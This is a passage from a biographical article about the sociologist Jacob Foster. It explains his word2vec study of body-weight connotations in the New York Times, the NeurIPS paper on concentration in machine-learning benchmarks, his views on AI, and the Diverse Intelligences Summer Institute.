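Becoming a member of a culture resembles this problem in some ways. Children are not given the rules and see only a small sample of what people do. The theory also helps explain how people can share a culture without each having learned exactly the same thing. If two newcomers each have a rule that fails for at most one greeting in ten, they will agree on at least eight greetings in ten, even if their rules are quite different. The comparison is imperfect because the formula assumes that examples are drawn at random from a world that stays the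 same, whereas parents choose what to show their children, and customs change while people are learning them.

Foster also adopted the neuroscientist David Marr's idea that any information-processing system can be explained at three levels. For a cash register, these are the problem it solves (working out what the customer owes), the method it uses (adding numerals) and its physical parts. A human cashier solves the same problem by the same method with entirely different parts. Sociologists of culture had mostly focused on the problem and had little to say about the method.

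### Learning about body weight from the news

In *Machine learning as a model for cultural learning*, Arseniev-Koehler and Foster (2020) proposed a method for studying how people learn the connotations of words, which is one kind of cultural learning. Alina Arseniev-Koehler was Foster's graduate student at UCLA, where he chaired both the master's and doctoral committees. The study appeared in *Sociological Methods & Research* in 2022 and won a graduate student paper award from a section of the American Sociological Association.

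Researchers had shown that American news reports present fatness as a moral failing, a health crisis and a problem of the poor, and that many Americans privately hold similar views. It was unclear how this public culture becomes private culture. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster suggested that people acquire schemata, mental patterns that work automatically and fill in what a situation leaves out. For example, someone who hears "programmer" and pictures a man is using a schema.

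To model this, they collected 103,581 *New York Times* articles from 1980 to mid-2016 that contained words such as "obese", "diet" or "fitness", and trained a program called word2vec on them. Word2vec produces word embeddings: it gives each word a position in a space, here with 500 dimensions, so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. It starts with random positions and plays a guessing game. Given a fragment such as "obesity is ? for health", it averages the positions of the surrounding words into a vector c and gives each word w in the vocabulary the probability

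P(w) = exp(u_w · c) / Σ exp(u_v · c)

where u_w is a second list of numbers that the program keeps for w, and the sum runs over every word v. It then adjusts its numbers slightly to make the word that actually appeared more likely, and moves on to the next fragment. (In practice it uses a shortcut, because the full sum is slow to compute.)

In the trained model, the nearest neighbor of "obese" was "overweight". The neighbors of "obesity epidemic" included "economic crisis" and "arms race", and the neighbors of "slim" included "blond". "Fat" referred mainly to food.

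To measure gender connotations, Arseniev-Koehler and Foster averaged the vectors of a set of feminine words, did the same for masculine words, and subtracted the masculine average from the feminine one. The subtraction largely cancels what the two groups have in common, such as referring to human beings, and leaves a direction that runs from masculine to feminine. In an invented two-dimensional space, if "woman" is at (0.6, 0.8) and "man" is at (−0.6, 0.8), the difference is (1.2, 0), which is horizontal. The score of any other word is the cosine of the angle between its vector and this direction, from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). A word at (0.28, 0.96) scores 0.28, so it is mildly feminine.

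They built directions for morality, health and social class in the same way and tested all four on words not used to build them. They then scored 36 words related to weight. Because small changes in the texts can alter embeddings, they trained 25 more models, each on a random 90 percent of the articles, and called a result robust only if it held in every one.

| Direction | Test words placed correctly | Words for fatness | Words for slenderness |
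|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 95% | Feminine; "flabby" and "being overweight" vary | Feminine |
| Morality | 97% | Immoral | "Slender", "slim" and "lithe" moral; "thin" and "skinny" tend toward immoral |
| Health | 92% | Unhealthy | Mostly healthy; "skinny" unhealthy, "thin" varies |
| Class | 98% | Low; "flab" and "fat" vary | Mostly high; "thin" varies |

A model that other researchers had trained on Google News gave similar results, so the pattern is not limited to one newspaper. Finding differences between "slender" and "thin" adds to earlier research, which had tended to treat such words as interchangeable.

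Some of the other results are harder to interpret. "Obese" is feminine, but "slender" and "slim" are almost equally feminine, and "diet", "exercise", "healthy" and "unhealthy" are feminine too. As Arseniev-Koehler and Foster noted, this suggests that news coverage associates bodies and health in general with women, so it is weak evidence that fatness in particular is seen as feminine. The morality and health directions also overlap considerably, with a cosine of 0.55. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster took this as a sign that moral and medical judgments reinforce each other, as historians had also argued. But the moral words came from a published list about purity and impurity, the part of morality closest to health, so the measured link between obesity and immorality may partly reflect a link between obesity and illness.

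The model's results for eating disorders differed from earlier findings. Researchers who read news articles closely had found that reporters portray people with eating disorders as victims and associate anorexia with high status. In the model, the words for these disorders are immoral and low-class, and "bulimia" is the second most immoral of the 36. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster pointed to neighbors such as "self induced" and "addict", and suggested that articles about illness often discuss its cost. The scores may also fail to separate an article's subject from how it portrays people, since even a sympathetic article about bulimia places the word among words for suffering and harm.

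### Do people learn this way?

Arseniev-Koehler and Foster concluded that if a simple learner with no previous opinions can absorb these associations just by predicting words, then ordinary language may be enough to teach them to readers and keep reinforcing them, without anyone noticing. The same would apply to software trained on such texts. They warned that research on bias in machine learning concentrated on legally protected attributes and so overlooked weight, a trait on which employers in most US states may legally discriminate.

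Arseniev-Koehler and Foster used Marr's levels to answer the objection that a program can arrive at human associations by a route no human takes. People and word2vec face the same problem, since both have to compress a great deal of experience with language into something usable. Their methods are at least similar. Word2vec learns from one fragment of text at a time, as a reader does, whereas older programs count how often every word occurs with every other, compress the whole table, and have to start again when new text arrives. Word2vec also learns by predicting and correcting its errors, as many psychologists believe the brain does, and its correction procedure is a general form of the Rescorla–Wagner model, a classic account of learning in psychology. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster made their weakest claim about the physical level, where word2vec has a few hundred artificial neurons and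 the brain has some 86 billion real ones.

They also conceded that word2vec differs from human learners in several ways. It weighs all aspects of a word equally, so it puts "overweight" close to "underweight", while people focus on the one way in which the two are opposites. It gives "fat" a single position, whether the word refers to butter or to a person. It learns from text alone, without exposure to bodies, films or advertisements, and it starts with no associations, whereas readers bring a lifetime of them to the newspaper.

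This answer makes word2vec a better candidate than the older programs, but it does not show that people learn as word2vec does. Other studies had found that embeddings reproduce human associations, for example between men and science, but very different ways of learning could produce the same associations. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster did not compare their scores for weight with those of readers. An earlier experiment by the sociologist Abigail Saguy and colleagues did test readers, and found that some news articles about obesity increased their prejudice. This supports the claim that people learn such attitudes from the news, but does not show how they learn them. A stronger test would give people different texts and see whether their associations shifted by the amounts that word2vec predicts.

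Researchers can measure the associations in texts without answering this question. A later overview of such methods, *Quantifying Culture from Embeddings to Generation*, cites the body-weight study as an example of measuring moral classifications directly from text. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster used embeddings similarly in a 2022 paper with Susan Cochran, Vickie Mays and Kai-Wei Chang, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The paper combined embeddings with topic modeling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to characterize violent deaths from written records.

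## Research on AI, the summer institute and the move to Indiana (2018–2026)

In the study of body weight, machine learning was a tool and a possible model of how people learn. Foster also studied machine learning researchers, asking how their habits shape what the field finds out, as he had done with chemists. The main paper from this work is *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021). Bernard Koch, who had led the study of metal bands, wrote it with Foster and two researchers at Google, Emily Denton and Alex Hanna. It won a best paper award at NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences on machine learning.

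### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a shared dataset, typically a large set of labeled photographs, with a score for comparing models. Researchers train their models on some of the photographs and test them on the rest, and the model that labels the most correctly holds the record. Government funders introduced the practice after the "AI winter" of the 1980s, a slump in the field, to find out what their grants were achieving.

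Koch and colleagues granted that benchmarks have served machine learning well. A rich institution can pay once to collect and label the data, and researchers everywhere can then use them. Comparing scores is also a faster way to judge a new method than peer review or arguments about theory. But a benchmark is only a stand-in for a real problem, and a program can score well by exploiting quirks of the data. If everyone works on the same few datasets, some of the field's apparent progress may come from exploiting those quirks.

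To find out how concentrated the field was, the team used Papers With Code, a catalog that researchers at Facebook had created and that volunteers largely filled. It connects papers to the datasets they use and to tasks such as face recognition or machine translation. The first analysis covers 2,063 datasets, 133 tasks and 26,691 papers. For each task, Koch and colleagues calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

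G = (average difference in uses between two datasets) / (2 × average uses per dataset)

G is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally often and 1 if they use only one. Suppose a task has four datasets, and papers have used them 13, 3, 3 and 1 times. The differences between the six possible pairs are 10, 10, 12, 0, 2 and 2, which average 6. The average number of uses is 5, so G is 6/(2 × 5), or 0.60. The median for real tasks in 2020 was also 0.60. The coefficient for income is about 0.41 in the United States and 0.63 in South Africa, the most unequal country in the World Bank's figures.

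Koch and colleagues estimated that concentration rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, after allowing for the size and age of each task. In the invented example, uses of 11, 4, 4 and 1 would give a G of 0.50, so a rise of 0.10 means that two of the twenty uses have moved to the leading dataset, which is a real but moderate shift for five years.

The paper describes the trend as concentration on "fewer and fewer datasets", which is slightly more than a Gini coefficient can show. The coefficient measures how unequally datasets are used, not how many there are, so a task with only two equally popular datasets has a G of 0. If someone adds a fifth dataset to the example and one paper uses it, G rises from 0.60 to 0.62, although nobody has abandoned the other four. Some of the measured rise could therefore come from new datasets that few people used.

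### Borrowed datasets

New datasets were plentiful. Koch and colleagues traced 960 datasets to the tasks their creators had designed them for, and found that researchers often ignored datasets made for their own task and borrowed ones made for another. ImageNet, for instance, began as a test of recognizing and locating objects in photographs, but researchers also use it to evaluate programs that generate images. The table gives the medians across tasks.

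| Type of task | Share of papers using a borrowed dataset | Share of datasets created for the task itself |
|---|---|---|
| All | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| General methods | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language | 27.4% | 76.0% |

Image generation is an extreme case. Only 7.49 percent of its papers used a dataset designed for generating images.

Borrowing can be harmless, as when researchers add new labels that adapt a dataset to its new purpose, but sometimes they use the dataset unchanged. The catalog does not record which they did, so the percentages alone cannot show how often a test fits its task badly. Koch and colleagues also did not have enough data to tell whether borrowing was becoming more common.

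Language research is the exception. It borrows fewer datasets and creates more, and its concentration rose more slowly, if at all. In some versions of the statistical model, the trend reversed. Koch and colleagues suggested that this may be because language communities are larger and so more self-sufficient, or because text is easier to collect and label than other data. They found only weak, statistically insignificant correlations between a community's size and its use of datasets, and left the question open.

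### Who makes the benchmarks

More than half of 43,140 recorded uses involved datasets from twelve institutions, most of them Western. The team assigned each dataset to the institution of its paper's last author, usually the senior author in this field. The Gini coefficient for institutions had risen above 0.80.

Koch and colleagues saw this as a "Matthew effect", the sociologists' term for the rich getting richer. Other researchers find a good score on a famous dataset more convincing than one on an obscure dataset, even if the obscure one suits the problem better. So the famous dataset attracts more papers, and both it and the institution behind it become more famous. In face recognition, four of the eight leading datasets, accounting for about a third of all uses, had been funded entirely by companies, the US military or the Chinese government. One of them, MS-Celeb-1M, was later withdrawn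 in a controversy over privacy.

As a remedy, Koch and colleagues proposed funding people at poorer institutions to build good datasets. NeurIPS had just created a separate track to reward work on datasets, but encouragement alone might not help much, since most communities already create more datasets than they import. Koch and colleagues also raised the possibility that the twelve institutions steer the field toward questions that suit them, but did not test it.

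They acknowledged that concentration can also have innocent causes. A benchmark's value is clear only after many people have used it, and few institutions can obtain medical records or logs from self-driving cars. Nobody knows how much concentration would be healthy. Foster's network papers compared each pattern with what chance would produce, but the 0.60 has no such baseline, and popularity is uneven in most things people choose. The increase in concentration is therefore more informative than its level.

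The catalog is imperfect because it covers few papers from before 2015, relies on volunteers to define tasks, and uses software that can link a dataset to a paper that mentions its name several times without using it. Koch and colleagues excluded uses where the paper and dataset shared no task, and got similar results when they relaxed some of their precautions.

The study is now partly out of date because its data end in June 2021. It divides machine learning into communities that each work on one task, which suits a period when researchers usually built a separate model for each task. Developers now test a general-purpose language model on many tasks. The study's figures don't apply to these models, although the concern about scores standing in for real abilities still does.

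Foster also co-authored "Predicting the future of AI with AI", which treats ideas in AI research as a growing network and uses machine learning to predict future links between them.

### Foster's views on AI

Foster's own writing on AI is mostly about what machines should be used for, and he is skeptical of building them simply to copy what people do. He and James Evans applied this view to literary scholarship in "Algorithmic abduction: Robots for alien reading", an essay in *Critical Inquiry* (2024). Scholars in the digital humanities often use computers to do familiar work faster, such as classifying poems by traditional categories. In the essay's opening, quoted by McCarty (2024), Evans and Foster object that "a good reader disrupts certainties in producing new ones". They argue that a program that imitates existing readers cannot do this, and they want "bad robots" that surprise and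 provoke.

Abduction is reasoning from a surprising fact to an explanation that would make it unsurprising. In Evans and Foster's version, a scholar first turns an existing theory into a Bayesian prior, a set of probabilities expressing what someone who believes the theory would expect. A program then looks through a huge number of possible readings, most of them ridiculous, for those that contradict the theory but have substantial support in the whole archive of texts. Bayes' rule shows how both can be true of the same reading:

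new odds = old odds × (probability of the texts if the reading is right / probability of the texts if it is wrong)

Suppose the theory gives a reading a 1 percent chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 99. If the texts are 200 times as probable when the reading is right as when it is wrong, the odds become 200 to 99, or about 67 percent. The texts don't raise the probability of a merely silly reading, so it stays near 1 percent.

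Like the null models in Foster's early work, the prior supplies the expectations against which something can be surprising. A program that tries millions of readings will find some that fit by luck. To guard against this, Evans and Foster say scholars should interpret the results and then test them on new texts, where a lucky fit is unlikely to hold up. A skeptical humanist might still ask whether an interpretation can have a probability.

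Foster made a broader argument about AI in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Transcript of the "Stories of Impact" podcast episode*, an interview from his years as an associate professor at UCLA. He said researchers would need a more general understanding of intelligence to get beyond the achievements of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, and to build machines that are "humane and actually beneficial to humanity". He therefore thought they should look for ideas in orangutans, slime molds and groups of scientists as well as in individual human minds. AI has since advanced a long way by extending deep learning, with few ideas drawn from organisms such as slime molds, so his argument now looks weak as a forecast of what more capable machines would need. It may still hold for the separate goal of making machines humane.

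He also regards that goal as political, judging by the title of his essay for the journal *Public Culture*, "From thin to thick: Toward a politics of human-compatible AI". His 2023 curriculum vitae lists several talks on related subjects, including one at the Santa Fe Institute in 2021 in which he called for "new paradigms for human-compatible collective intelligence".

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group or system to solve problems or produce knowledge beyond what its members could alone. Foster has lectured on science as an example of it since at least 2015. In the podcast interview he said that scientists and their technologies can together do things that the same people could not do if they were organized differently. On this view, the caution of chemists and the popularity of a few benchmarks are faults in how the group is organized, and a group can have such faults even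 when its members are clever and behave sensibly. From 2021 he used the phrase "collective (un)intelligence" in some of his titles.

### The Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute

Foster's interest in other kinds of minds led to the Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute (DISI), which he founded in 2018 with Erica Cartmill, then a colleague at UCLA. Cartmill studies animal cognition and communication, including humor and teasing in great apes. The idea grew out of conversations with Andrew Serazin, who had been a Rhodes Scholar at Oxford with Foster and had become president of the Templeton World Charity Foundation. The foundation was looking for new subjects to support. (It is separate from the John Templeton Foundation, which had paid for the metaknowledge network.) Foster argued for a summer school because younger scientists can still acquire the habit of asking big questions, which established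 scientists have often lost even though they are free to ask them.

The first session ran for two weeks at the University of St Andrews in Scotland. Meredith (2018) announced 40 to 45 fully funded places for graduate students and postdocs, and three themes: the intelligence of other species, how culture and technology shape human abilities, and artificial intelligence. The institute later grew to three weeks and began to admit artists and storytellers. It met online in 2020 and 2021.

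Participants hear lectures from many fields and then work in teams on projects that none of them could do alone. Foster's favorite example of what he hopes for is a pair of talks that happened to be back to back. Elinor Ochs, a linguistic anthropologist, spoke about storytelling, and David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, gave a technical talk about evolution and learning. In the discussion, it became clear that stories played much the same role in Ochs's account as models did in Krakauer's.

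For this to happen, people have to admit what they do not understand, which Foster thinks academic careers discourage. In *What Happened at "the one meeting not to miss?"* (Templeton World Charity Foundation, 2023), he says that if he offers an idea about neuroscience, he risks looking foolish because he forgets the names of the parts of the brain. A generous listener may still notice that the idea is interesting.

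The institute has no agreed definition of intelligence. Kensy Cooperrider, its associate director, said in the podcast interview that any definition would seem inadequate. Cartmill stressed the plural "intelligences", which is meant to keep people from measuring every mind against one human standard. The lack of a definition makes it easy for a bee researcher and a computer scientist to start talking, but harder to say when they have found something in common. The general theory Foster hopes for will eventually require concepts precise enough to make it testable.

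He has compared the institute to the early meetings that helped establish artificial intelligence and cognitive science as fields, and called this hope "crazily ambitious." Participants have told the directors that it restored their faith in academia. But most of the published evidence for its success comes from its directors and its funder, and any research showing that a new field has formed would take longer to appear.

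The Templeton World Charity Foundation gave about $3.5 million to plan the institute, run the pilot and build a research community between 2017 and 2023, according to Foster's curriculum vitae. The John Templeton Foundation has also supported a project to hold the institute every year at St Andrews. Cooperrider hosts the institute's podcast, *Many Minds*, which releases conversations about human, animal and artificial minds every two weeks.

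### Indiana

Foster gave a talk on "How Complex Wholes Become Smarter than their Parts" to Indiana University's informatics department in March 2023. He joined the university soon afterward, most likely in late 2023. The exact date is uncertain because his Indiana page gives 2023 as the end of his time at UCLA, but his curriculum vitae from that fall still lists UCLA as his employer and includes committee work there for 2023–2024.

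Cartmill has also moved to Indiana, where she and Foster direct the university's new Center for Possible Minds. They still direct the summer institute. Foster also runs a laboratory called ESOTERIC, and he has been an external professor at the Santa Fe Institute since 2023. His biography for a 2025 event, *24h Envisioning Intelligences*, adds non-ordinary states of consciousness and "alternative approaches to AI" to his older interests in culture and collective intelligence.

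In his largest current project, *Building Diverse Intelligences through Compositionality and Mechanism Design*, Foster studies how the parts of a system have to fit together for the whole to be intelligent. An institution, for instance, consists of people, who themselves consist of smaller parts that also solve problems. One approach is compositionality, the principle that the behavior of a whole follows from its parts and the way they are combined. The other is mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules under which people who pursue their own interests produce a good result for everyone. An example is an auction in which bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them.

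The Templeton World Charity Foundation awarded UCLA about $1.75 million for the project in 2022. Its grant of about $1.16 million to Indiana runs from August 2025 to August 2027 and may include money left over from the UCLA award. The project's leaders met at the Santa Fe Institute in March 2026. The foundation also announced in October 2025 that Indiana would collaborate with St Andrews on one of three new research centers (*TWCF Launches Three Global Diverse Intelligences Research Hubs*).

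Foster and Evans have also planned a book together. It is called "Knowing", and in 2023 it was under contract with Princeton University Press.
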